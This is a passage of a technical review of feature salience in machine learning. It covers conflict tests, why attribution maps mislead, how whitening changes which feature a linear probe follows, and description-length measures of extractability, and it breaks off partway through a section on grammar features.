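# Measuring feature salience and whether it predicts which correlate a learner relies on

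## The question and how reliance on a feature is tested

In machine learning, a feature's salience is how prominent or easy to use it is for a given learner, apart from how well it predicts the right answer. Salience matters most when more than one feature fits the training data. Suppose a language model is trained to separate code with Spanish comments and names from English prose. It can reach a perfect score by recognising code, by recognising Spanish, or by some mixture of the two. How it then labels a Spanish newspaper article or a program with English comments depends on which property it learned, and the training data alone do not determine that.

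A natural guess is that the learner picks up whichever feature is most salient, and that low-salience features rarely drive generalization. Here, a feature is a property of an input that can be stated as a function of that input, such as "is in Spanish". A correlate is a feature that goes together with the label in the training data, or with the reward if the system learns by trial and error. If the designer wanted a code detector, "is code" is the intended feature and "is in Spanish" is a shortcut feature. If the designer had wanted a language detector, the names would swap even though the data would be the same.

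Predictivity is how often a feature alone gives the right label in training. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) write it as the probability that the label equals the sign of the feature. In the Spanish example, both features have a predictivity of 1, so predictivity cannot explain why a learner would prefer one over the other.

### The two-by-two grid

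Crossing the two features gives four kinds of text. The designer trains the learner on the two kinds where the features agree and holds out the other two.

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | training, label X | held out |
| English | held out | training, label Y |

A text from a held-out cell is a conflict case, where two features that agreed in training point to different answers. The trained model's reliance on a feature is how far its output follows that feature in conflict cases.

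An ordinary test set cannot show which feature a learner relies on, because its examples come from the same source as the training data. Here it contains only Spanish code and English prose, so a model that detects only Spanish gets a perfect score. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the image. Shape, location and a count of white pixels all solved the training set and a matching test set. When the objects appeared elsewhere, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had relied on location.

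*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) uses the same design on language models, with 20 ambiguous tasks that each pair one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. It adds control tasks with unambiguous training data to test whether the model represents each feature well enough to learn it. Without these controls, a model's reliance on one feature over the other is hard to interpret, because the model may be unable to learn the other feature.

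Counting the labels on conflict cases throws away how firmly the model commits to them. Log-odds keep that information. The log-odds of X over Y are the natural logarithm of P(X)/P(Y), and their unit is the nat. Zero nats means even odds, 1 nat means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and 5 nats about 148 to 1. A model that goes by language answers X on Spanish prose and Y on English code, so its reliance on language over code is

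$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{P(X \mid \text{Spanish prose})}{P(Y \mid \text{Spanish prose})} + \ln\frac{P(Y \mid \text{English code})}{P(X \mid \text{English code})}\right]$$

Suppose a model gives X a probability of 0.98 on Spanish prose and Y a probability of 0.88 on English code. The two terms are 3.9 and 2.0 nats, and D is about 2.9. A negative D would mean that the model relies on whether the text is code.

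Because D averages over both cells, it cancels the effect of a general leaning towards X, which makes a model look like a language detector on Spanish prose and like a code detector on English code. But a D near zero can come from a model that is undecided in both cells, one that answers X to everything, or one that has learned the rule "Spanish or code". The value for each cell should therefore be reported alongside the average.

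When the features predict the label imperfectly, the best possible classifier may use both. Hermann and colleagues therefore compute how much a statistically optimal classifier would rely on a feature given the same data, and subtract that from the trained network's reliance. They call the difference shortcut bias, meaning reliance that the statistics of the data do not justify.

### Four kinds of learner

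The most constrained learner in this literature is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to its output) while the model stays fixed. The probe can weight what is already in the representation but cannot change it. A fine-tuned classifier is a pretrained model whose own weights are updated as it learns the new labels, so it can in principle strengthen a feature that was weakly represented at first.

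Developers train a reward model to score responses, using pairs in which a person or another model preferred one response. A correlate here is a feature that tends to accompany being preferred. If the better responses in the data also tend to be longer, length is a possible shortcut, and a conflict case is a pair in which the shorter response is better. The difference between the two scores is usually the log-odds that one response is preferred over the other, so the arithmetic above still applies.

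A policy is a model that acts, by writing text or moving through a game, and training reinforces whatever earned reward. Its conflict cases are situations where two things that used to earn reward together call for different actions. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the test from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. A language model can also be tested without any training. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) puts the ambiguous examples in the prompt and uses the model's answers to determine which feature it took from them.

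### Why behaviour is better evidence than attribution maps

An attribution map scores every part of an input, such as every pixel of an image, by its importance to the model's output. Such maps are attractive because they need no conflict cases. However, *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) uses watermarks to demonstrate a fault in these maps when they are used to answer questions about salience.

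They made three datasets from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the confounded set, a translucent watermark covers 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it helps to predict the label. In the balanced set, it covers half of each, and the third set has no watermarks. Networks trained on the confounded set learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC (the chance that a random dog image gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat image, with 0.5 for guessing) was 0.92 on test images with the same bias but fell to 0.79 on balanced images. Networks trained on balanced images stayed at about 0.89 on all three test sets. A network's behaviour across the test sets therefore shows whether it uses the watermark.

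The attribution maps barely differ between networks trained in the three ways. Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods to the same test images with and without the watermark, and divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it for all three kinds of training, including training without watermarks. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 42 to 72% of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method and the training sets compared. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained 2 to 3%.

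A simple edge-detection filter, with no trained model, gave a similar pattern. The team also inverted the colour code, so that dark pixels had high values. The networks classified about as well as before, but two of the five methods now consistently gave the area less importance with the watermark than without it. A second study, using photographs brightened or darkened as a whole, gave consistent results for four of the five methods.

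Clark and colleagues tested only one standard architecture, with default settings. The 2 to 3% figure means the maps carry a little information about what the networks learned. Still, anyone who measured reliance with these maps would conclude that models use salient features, whether or not they do.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to distrust attribution scores as well. It covers methods with two properties. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline, and if a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, its scores match those the functions would get individually. The popular methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst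 case, such scores are no better than random guessing for inferring whether the output is sensitive to a feature, because models with identical scores can behave in arbitrarily different ways. They propose querying the model many times with changed inputs instead, and a conflict test is one such query.

Conflict tests, like the maps, don't help with signals that the practitioner does not know about in advance, because somebody has to name the two features before building the grid. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) examines such signals.

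These tests also have critics, mostly among people who study whether image classifiers rely on shape or texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that a forced choice shows which of two conflicting cues a model follows, which may differ from how much it needs that cue on ordinary images. They suppress one cue at a time instead. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture and only 28% when they scrambled local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, answer that smoothing and scrambling may destroy different amounts of information about the category. They replaced the scrambling with a continuous distortion and matched the two operations on how much of that information they destroy. All five convolutional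 networks they tested then lost more accuracy from the smoothing, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture.

Both teams use "reliance" for dependence on ordinary inputs, so their figures are not interchangeable with results from conflict cases. The forced choice is a more direct way to predict what a model will do when two features indicate different answers, because it tests the model in that situation.

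A cue-conflict test needs careful construction. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, find that in the standard set of shape-texture conflict images, one cue is often much stronger than the other. They also show that the usual ratio score is the same for a model with 8% shape and 2% texture accuracy as for one with 80% and 20%. The corresponding precaution for a text grid is to check that every passage has both properties its cell requires.

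### Three versions of the claim

"Low-salience features seldom drive generalization" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

The mildest version of the claim is that a learner relies more on the more salient of two equally predictive features. Hermann and colleagues found this in synthetic data with two features that were each right 90% of the time. Networks relied more on the one that the experimenters had scaled up. A stronger version is that a learner can rely more on a salient feature than on a more predictive one. The same experiments support this if the difference in scale is large enough. When the shortcut was scaled up 64 times and was right 85% of the time, while the other feature was right 90% of the time, networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier would.

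The remaining version is that salience has a floor, a level below which learners hardly ever use a feature. Designers would most like this version to be true, because they could then ignore faint correlates, but it is also the hardest to establish. Losing one contest does not show that a feature is below a floor. If "is code" loses to "is in Spanish", it might still beat a fainter feature, and salience could break ties all the way down the scale without any floor. Evidence for a floor would have to show that a feature loses to nearly every rival, or that learners do not use it even when no other feature predicts the label as well.

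### Circularity and selection

Burgert and colleagues remark that a model may prefer a cue in a conflict because the cue is more salient. This explains the preference only if "salient" means more than "wins conflicts". The explanation is circular if researchers infer salience from the outcome it is supposed to predict. The circularity is harder to notice when the salience measure partly reflects how well the cue predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut (roughly, its salience) rose when the experimenters made the shortcut agree with the true label more often. Hermann and colleagues make a similar complaint about an earlier theoretical measure of which features dominate a solution.

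The remedy is to measure salience beforehand, on data in which the two features vary independently, and then predict which feature the learner will rely on in contests not used in the measurement. A strength score fitted to the results of pairwise contests can pass this test if it predicts the results for pairs left out of the fit. Even then, the score summarises which features beat which without explaining why.

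Selection is harder to fix. Experimenters choose the pairs, and they have good reason to choose striking shortcuts, because a paper about a model that ignores a dull one is less interesting. They also usually make the correlation perfect or nearly so. The choice of dataset matters a lot too. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark do poorly on another, and that some benchmarks do not measure performance meaningfully. Even a designed dataset can contain unplanned correlates. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that in Waterbirds, a standard dataset of land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, the fact that most of the birds are land birds became a shortcut itself.

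A win rate over chosen pairs therefore estimates how often the salient feature wins when two features compete. It does not measure how often, or to what extent, features compete in ordinary training data, and running more grids would not measure this either.

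## Salience as movement in the representation

Researchers can measure one kind of salience before any contest between features, by how far changing a feature moves a model's internal activations. The activations for a passage form a point in a space with many dimensions. Translating the passage from English into Spanish moves that point, and so does rewriting it from prose into code. If the translation moves it further, language is the more salient feature by this measure.

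### Three measures of movement

Variance explained is the share of the total variance in the activations that a feature's value accounts for. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, compute it with a linear regression that runs the opposite way from a probe, predicting the activations from the feature. Let φ(x) be the activations for input x and f(x) the feature's value, each with its average subtracted. The researchers fit the weights W on one held-out dataset and compute R² on another:

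$$R^2_f = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W f(x)-\phi(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(x)\rVert^2}$$

An R² of 0.5 means that knowing the feature's value halves the squared error of the best guess at the activations.

Activation difference is the distance between the mean activations with the feature, μ₁, and without it, μ₀:

$$\Delta_f = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_0 \rVert$$

Both measures need data in which the features vary independently, because otherwise the figure for Spanish would include the movement that code causes.

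The two measures can disagree because variance also depends on how common a feature is. If a fraction p of inputs has a feature, the feature accounts for variance equal to p(1−p) times the squared activation difference. A feature present in 10% of inputs accounts for 36% as much variance as one present in 50%, even if both move the activations equally far.

The whitened activation difference also takes account of noise, meaning the variation among inputs that have the same feature values. If Σ is the covariance matrix of that noise, the whitened difference is

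$$\tilde\Delta_f = \sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)}$$

When the noise in different directions is uncorrelated, this is the same as dividing the movement along each direction by the standard deviation of the noise in that direction, then computing the distance as before. A small movement in a direction with little noise can then count for more than a large movement in a noisy direction.

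*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) gives a reason to use both forms. The direction activations must move in for a model to treat a feature as having the opposite value can differ from the direction that best separates the two classes. The plain difference between the means estimates the direction of movement, and multiplying it by Σ⁻¹ gives the separating direction. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the plain difference to study what happens inside a model, on the grounds that it has more causal influence on the output than a logistic-regression probe. It applies the covariance correction only to measure accuracy.

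### Why a probe should follow the larger difference

Suppose feature A shifts the activations by a vector **a** when it is present and by −**a** when it is absent, and feature B does the same with a vector **b**. The two activation differences are then 2|**a**| and 2|**b**|. If the shifts add, the four cells of the grid have average activations of **a**+**b**, **a**−**b**, −**a**+**b** and −**a**−**b**.

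The training data contain only the cells where the features agree, with **a**+**b** labelled X and −**a**−**b** labelled Y. A difference-of-means probe points from the average of one class to the average of the other, so its direction is **a**+**b**. It scores an input by taking the dot product with that direction, and answers X if the score is positive. On the conflict case where A is present and B is absent, the average score is

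$$(\mathbf a+\mathbf b)\cdot(\mathbf a-\mathbf b)=|\mathbf a|^2-\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b+\mathbf b\cdot\mathbf a-|\mathbf b|^2=|\mathbf a|^2-|\mathbf b|^2$$

The cross terms cancel at any angle between **a** and **b**, so it does not matter whether the two features overlap in the representation. If A has the larger shift, the score is positive and the probe predicts X, the label that feature A indicates. In the other conflict case, the score has the same size and the opposite sign, so the prediction again matches A.

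When gradient descent trains a logistic probe from zero weights on balanced classes, the first step is exactly in the difference-of-means direction. The probe therefore starts by following the feature with the larger shift, though this may change later in training.

The derivation assumes that the shifts add. If Spanish moves the activations differently for code than for prose, the two held-out cells can give different results. The formula also describes only each cell's average, and noise can put individual passages on the other side of the boundary. Finding out how well measured activation differences predict the outcome in a real language model therefore requires experiments.

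### How whitening can reverse the result

Let **a** and **b** be at right angles, with lengths 3 and 2. The score on the conflict case is 9 − 4 = 5, so the probe follows A. Suppose that unrelated properties of the text, such as its topic, also move the activations, with a standard deviation of 3 along **a** and 1 along **b**. Whitening rescales the space so that this noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, which shrinks A's shift from 3 to 1 and leaves B's at 2.

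| | A's shift | B's shift | Score on the conflict case | Feature the probe follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 3 | 2 | 9 − 4 = 5 | A |
| Whitened activations | 1 | 2 | 1 − 4 = −3 | B |

The same algebra applies after whitening, so the cross terms still cancel. But B is now the more salient feature, because it moves the activations further relative to the noise, even though A moves them further in absolute terms. Which measure matters depends on how the researcher fits the probe.

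Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give a formula that connects the two cases. It applies to ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty λ on the squared weights. Consider the principal components of the activations, a set of uncorrelated directions that together contain all the variance. Along each one, the probe's weight is

$$w=\frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n}$$

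where cov is the covariance between the activations and the label, σ² is the variance of the activations along that component, and n is the number of training examples. A very large penalty swamps the variance term and leaves weights proportional to the covariance. With two balanced classes, that is the difference-of-means probe. With no penalty, the formula divides by the variance, which gives the whitened probe. (The variance here includes the difference between the classes as well as the noise, but with two balanced classes this affects only the length of the weight vector.)

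In the worked example, A contributes 9/(9 + λ/n) to the score and B subtracts 4/(1 + λ/n). The two are equal when λ/n is 5.4. With a weaker penalty the probe follows B, and with a stronger one it follows A. Two researchers with the same model and training data could therefore get probes that rely on different features just because they chose different penalties.

Logistic probes, which are more common in practice, behave differently when they have no penalty. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, consider training data that a linear boundary can separate perfectly. On such data, gradient descent without a penalty moves a logistic probe towards the max-margin classifier, the one whose boundary leaves the widest gap between the classes. If v_k is the probe's weight along principal component k in whitened coordinates,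 and σ_k² is the variance there, this classifier minimises

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\sigma_k^2}$$

among all those that separate the classes with a fixed minimum score. Weight is cheap where the variance is high, so the classifier favours high-variance directions. Adding the usual penalty on squared weights creates the same preference. So "unregularized" means opposite things for the two types of probe. A least-squares probe without a penalty ignores the scale of the activations (provided there are more examples than dimensions), while a logistic probe on separable data still favours large movements. In the noise-free version of the example, the max-margin boundary is exactly the difference-of-means one.

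Holstege and colleagues tested whether whitening reduces reliance on shortcuts in three standard datasets. They measured worst-group accuracy, the probe's accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut it handles worst. Whitening raised it by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut. It also raised it significantly on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where negation words are a shortcut for judging how two sentences relate, although the whitened probe used lower-variance directions there too. Whitening removes the probe's bias toward the feature with the larger movement, which helps only if that feature is the shortcut.

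It can also make things worse when there are few examples relative to the number of dimensions. The estimated variance in some directions is then close to zero, and dividing by it inflates directions that carry almost no information. Holstege and colleagues use a corrected estimate of the covariance to limit this.

### Equal accuracy, unequal variance

The derivation takes the sizes of the shifts as given. Lampinen and colleagues studied what determines them by training networks to report several features at once, each through its own output. The features were statistically independent, and in nearly all the experiments the networks learned all of them to high accuracy. Differences in how much variance each feature explained were therefore not due to one feature being more useful for the task or to the network failing to learn another.

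In the simplest experiment, the input was a list of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was the parity of four others (whether an odd number of them were ones). A small feed-forward network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one more slowly, and ended with perfect accuracy on held-out data for both. *Representation biases*, a follow-up paper by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature still explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, while the hard feature explained only around 5%. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew most when accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest.

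One possible reason is that the network learned the easy feature first. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until the networks had learned it, then added the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature soon overtook the hard one and explained more variance at the end. Training on the easy feature first made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway.

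The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute a hard feature in many ways. It can work out parity by first counting the ones, for example, and a regression on parity misses the variance that the count produces. The researchers ran another regression with a separate indicator for every possible pattern of the four inputs, which captures any function of them. A gap remained when the network had learned both features together, but it vanished, and in some cases reversed slightly, when the network had learned the hard feature first. So learning order and the variety of possible computations together account for most of the gap, at least in these small networks.

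### Prevalence, position and exceptions

How often a feature occurs also affects how much variance it explains. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features, with one of each present in 50% of the inputs and the other in 10%. The rare features explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty, although accuracy was perfect for all four. They suggest that common features in effect receive more training updates, so the network learns them earlier. But part of the effect may be arithmetic. The test data had the same proportions as the training data, so a rare feature would account for only 36% as much variance as a common one with the same activation difference. Comparing activation differences would show how much of the gap remains.

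The researchers also tested transformers, the type of network behind current language models, which read a string of letters and produced a series of judgements about it, such as whether one part matched a target sequence. They randomised the order of the judgements in 128 datasets. Features that came earlier in the output generally explained more variance in the decoder, the part that writes the output, while position had little effect in the encoder, the part that reads the input. The team measured each decoder feature at the point where it appeared in the output, so the decoder figures, unlike the parity figures, do not describe features competing within one set of activations.

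The number of possible answers also affected how much variance a feature explained. In an experiment with English sentences, a noun's identity explained more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural. Variance explained therefore depends partly on how the designers set up the outputs, which has little to do with how salient the feature is in the text.

The preference for easy features also has exceptions. In image networks without residual connections (links that let information skip layers), colour explained the most variance at the end of the convolutional layers. In ResNets, which have these links, shape explained the most, even though these networks also learned colour first and shape last. Adding distractor objects to the images and reducing the task to two-way classifications shifted the ResNets' preference back to colour and texture. Dropout, which randomly switches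 off units during training, also reversed the preference for easy features in small feed-forward networks with some optimizers, including the widely used Adam, but only at the end of training. It did not do so in transformers on the letter task.

These exceptions make it risky to infer variance explained from a feature's apparent difficulty. Anyone using variance as a salience measure has to measure it in the model and layer that the new learner will read.

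### Variance and what the model uses now

In the parity experiment, the hard feature completely determined one of the two outputs but explained around 5% of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues checked that the measured activity controlled the network's answers. They took the difference between the activations that their regression predicted with and without a feature, and added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This flipped the network's answer about that feature for every test input. It left the answers about the other feature unchanged, except when they moved the activations extremely far along the hard feature's direction.

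A smaller change was enough to flip the answer about the hard feature. The output layer can give a small shift large weights, so a feature that shifts the representation only slightly can control an output as reliably as one that shifts it a lot. A researcher who looks only at the highest-variance directions can miss a feature that causes only a small shift. With just the top two principal components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance until at least four were kept.

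Emneby and colleagues found a similar example in the language model Llama-2-7B, where they looked for a direction that controls the model's answer about when a person was born. The ridge probe that best shifted the answer pointed in a direction with a variance of 3.83. It put little weight on the top principal component, which had a variance of 25,570.

A feature can also account for much of the variance without being essential to the model's output. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. Munigety used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate components, and found fifteen components that responded to particular names. Together they explained 30.7% of the variance at that layer. Removing all fifteen reduced the model's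 average preference for the right name over the wrong one only from 3.71 to 3.33 nats, and the model still chose correctly on 98% of the test sentences. The result covers one small model and one task, and the model probably has other ways of passing on the same information.

Ignoring variance and treating every direction as equally important does not solve the problem either. *Representation biases* points out that at most two dimensions of the parity network's last hidden layer can affect its two outputs. That layer has 64 units, so most of its directions have no effect on behaviour.

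### Variance and what a new learner uses

The output layer of a trained network already has large weights for the network's faint features. A new classifier trained on the same activations has to learn such weights from scratch. Variance might therefore predict which features the new classifier will use, even where it poorly predicts which ones the existing network uses.

Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training new linear and nonlinear classifiers on the representations of networks that had already learned both an easy and a hard feature. The new task's label depended on both features, which predicted it equally well. The researchers varied how predictive the features were, then used test data in which the features were no longer correlated to measure how much the classifiers relied on each. When predictivity was low, the classifiers relied equally on both features. As it rose, they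 relied more on the easy one, and they strongly preferred it when both features were highly predictive. The results were similar for linear and nonlinear classifiers.

The algebra helps explain why predictivity matters. If both features are often wrong, the classifier fits the data best by giving them equal influence, and it can do so whatever the size of their shifts. If both are almost always right, many different combinations fit the training data nearly as well, so the size of the shifts can determine how much influence each feature gets. This includes the case that matters most for shortcut learning, in which both features predict the label perfectly.

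This is good evidence that a representation can bias whatever is built on it toward one feature over another. It is weaker evidence that variance is the cause, because the network represented the hard feature in fewer units as well as with less variance, and either difference could have affected the new classifiers. A cleaner test would be to stretch the activations along the hard feature's direction until that feature explained as much variance as the easy one, then retrain the classifiers. If the preference for the easy feature disappeared, variance would be the likely cause.

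## Salience as ease of extraction

How quickly a new learner picks up a feature depends on how far the feature moves the activations, on noise, and on how the feature is encoded. A feature may lie along a single direction or appear only in a complicated combination of many units. Researchers can measure the combined effect by training a classifier to detect the feature and recording how much data or effort it needs. The less it needs, the more extractable the feature is.

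### Why probe accuracy is a poor measure

The accuracy of a probe trained to detect a feature is an obvious score for salience, but it often does little to distinguish features because, with enough training data, probes detect many of them almost perfectly. If probes for "is in Spanish" and "is code" both reach 99% accuracy, those scores give no reason to expect a learner to prefer one feature over the other.

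Accuracy can also rank tasks in the wrong order. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with its part of speech. For a control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, the probe has to memorise them word by word. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe scored 96.3% on the control task and 93.7% on the real one.

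Earlier researchers got around this by giving the probe less data or a smaller network to limit how much it could memorise. But the result then depends on which limit the researcher chooses.

Measuring how much information the activations contain about the feature does not help either. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, point out that an intercepted encrypted message contains a lot of information about the enemy's plan, even though decrypting it may take an infeasible amount of computation. Judged only by information content, the raw pixels of an image are at least as good as any representation computed from them.

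Whitney and colleagues propose counting examples instead. If L(n) is the average loss on new data of a probe trained on n examples, and ε is the loss that counts as success, the sample complexity is

$$n_\varepsilon=\min\{\,n : L(n)\le \varepsilon\,\}$$

The number of labelled examples a probe needs to reach a performance threshold is easy to interpret. A probe might need 200 labelled passages to detect Spanish and 2,000 to detect code. But the number depends on the threshold, and it ignores how performance changes before that point. Two features that cross the threshold at 2,000 examples get the same score even if the probe was close to the threshold after 50 examples for one and still at chance after 1,000 for the other.

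### Description length

Description length uses the whole learning curve. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of passages, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, Alice can use its predictions to shorten the message. A label that the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.04 bits when it is 0.97, and about 6.6 bits when it is 0.01, so a confident mistake adds many bits to the message.

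Bob does not have a trained probe at the start. In the online code that Voita and Titov use, Alice therefore sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any predictions. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, from the same random starting point, and Alice uses it to encode the second block. They retrain on both blocks before she sends the third, and so on. If there are K possible labels and the first block contains n₁ of them, the total is

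$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1\log_2 K+\sum_{b=2}^{B}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{block }b}\log_2\frac{1}{q_b(y_j\mid x_j)}$$

where B is the number of blocks, y_j is the label of passage j, x_j is its activations, and q_b is the probe trained on all the blocks before block b.

Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no labels are encoded in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. The first block takes 1 bit per label for any feature. The next three blocks take 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05 bits per label for an easy feature, and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for a hard one.

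| Labels in the block | Examples the probe has trained on | Easy feature (bits) | Hard feature (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 × 0.2 = 20 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 × 0.05 = 10 | 200 × 0.6 = 120 |
| 600 | 400 | 600 × 0.05 = 30 | 600 × 0.3 = 180 |
| Total: 1,000 | | 160 | 490 |

Sending the labels without learning anything would take 1,000 bits. Another common way to report the result is compression, which is 1,000 divided by a feature's total. It is 6.3 for the easy feature and 2.0 for the hard one. A third feature that took 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05 bits per label in successive blocks would total 340 bits. By the last block, the probe predicts this feature as well as the easy one, so a test of the final probe would find no difference, but its description length is more than twice that of the easy feature.

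In the ELMo experiment, description length puts the tasks in the right order. On the lowest layer, the part-of-speech labels took 173 kilobits and the random tags 302, even though the probe was more accurate on the random tags. One layer up, the accuracies were 97.5% and 91.9%, while the random tags took more than five times as many bits (515 against 96). Voita and Titov also tried a code in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, with similar results, and they found description length more stable than accuracy when they changed the probe's size and depth. (Description length is also the basis of a theory of why learners prefer simple rules, but here it serves only as a measurement.)

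### What surplus description length repairs

Description length depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose a few labels are wrong, so no probe can do better than 0.05 bits per label on the easy feature. Another 9,000 labels would then raise its description length from 160 to 610 bits without making the feature any harder to extract.

The order of two features can also change with the number of examples. Whitney and colleagues give an example in which the label is the parity of certain bits in a long string. One representation is a copy of the label with some errors, and the other is the string itself. The flawed copy gives the shorter description when there are few examples, but the string does once there are enough for a learner to work out the parity rule exactly.

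They found the same kind of reversal in ELMo. With 461 labelled examples, describing the part-of-speech labels took fewer nats using the lowest layer (885) than using the middle one (1,009). With 474,838 examples, it took more using the lowest layer (92,403) than using the middle one (52,649).

Their remedy is surplus description length, which counts only the loss above the chosen tolerance ε:

$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\bigl(0,\;L(i)-\varepsilon\bigr)$$

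Once the probe reaches the tolerance, more data adds nothing to the surplus. With a tolerance of 0.05 bits, the easy feature in the worked example has a surplus of 95 bits from the first block and 15 from the second, and the total stays at 110 however many labels follow. The hard feature has already accumulated 440 bits without reaching the tolerance, so we know only that its surplus is more than 440. Such a lower bound is useful because it shows that there is too little data for a verdict. In the ELMo experiment, all three layers gave only lower bounds with 461 examples. With the full dataset, the middle layer's surplus was 2,765 nats and the lowest layer's was more than 40,882.

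However, researchers have to choose the tolerance, and a probe may need a lot of data to reach it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes subtracting the trained model's test loss instead, which researchers can compute for a dataset of any size. They then also need to report the final loss, because the excess is close to zero both for a very easy feature and for one the probe learns nothing about. In the second case, the probe's loss during training equals its loss at the end.

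### Four synthetic features

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether extractability predicts which feature a fine-tuned model adopts. They began with the language model BERT, which, when fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, tends to answer yes if the second sentence reuses the words of the first. It therefore infers "the judge followed the lawyer" from "the lawyer followed the judge". This was puzzling because probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, and the correct answer was no for 10% of the training examples with overlapping words.

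They hypothesized that a model needs fewer counterexamples to adopt the intended feature if that feature is easy to extract relative to the shortcut. They define relative extractability as the shortcut's description length divided by the intended feature's, so a ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier to extract. If the easy feature in the worked example is the shortcut and the hard one is intended, the ratio is 160/490, or 0.33.

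They first trained an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, from scratch on 200,000 lists of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2, and there were four intended features:

| Intended feature | Description length (kilobits) | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 appears | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242.20 | 0.001 |
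| The first and last numbers are equal | 397.64 | 0.001 |

At first, half the lists had both the shortcut and the intended feature, and half had neither. The team then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the lists with counterexamples that had only the shortcut. When the intended feature was that the list contained the number 1, the network made no errors on conflict cases once 0.1% of the training data were counterexamples. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers matched, the network still made errors when counterexamples were a large share of the data.

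The result fits the hypothesis, but the test is coarse because it has no intermediate cases. Three of the intended features take over 400 times as many bits as the shortcut, and the fourth takes slightly fewer than the shortcut. Two of the figures also exceed the 200 kilobits that Alice would need without any learning, because the network overfitted the small early blocks and made confident mistakes on the next ones. This is a weakness of the online code, since the difficulty it measures is partly a tendency to overfit.

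### Twenty pairs in English

The second experiment used more varied features. The intended feature was always whether a sentence obeys a rule of English grammar. The three rules concern agreement between subject and verb, words such as "ever" that need a negative context, and sentences such as "I know what you recognized", in which the verb's object has moved. The shortcuts included particular words, sentence length, tense, and whether certain nouns were singular. In one dataset, for example, all the grammatical training sentences contained "no" or "not". "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is a counterexample because it contains "not" but is ungrammatical.

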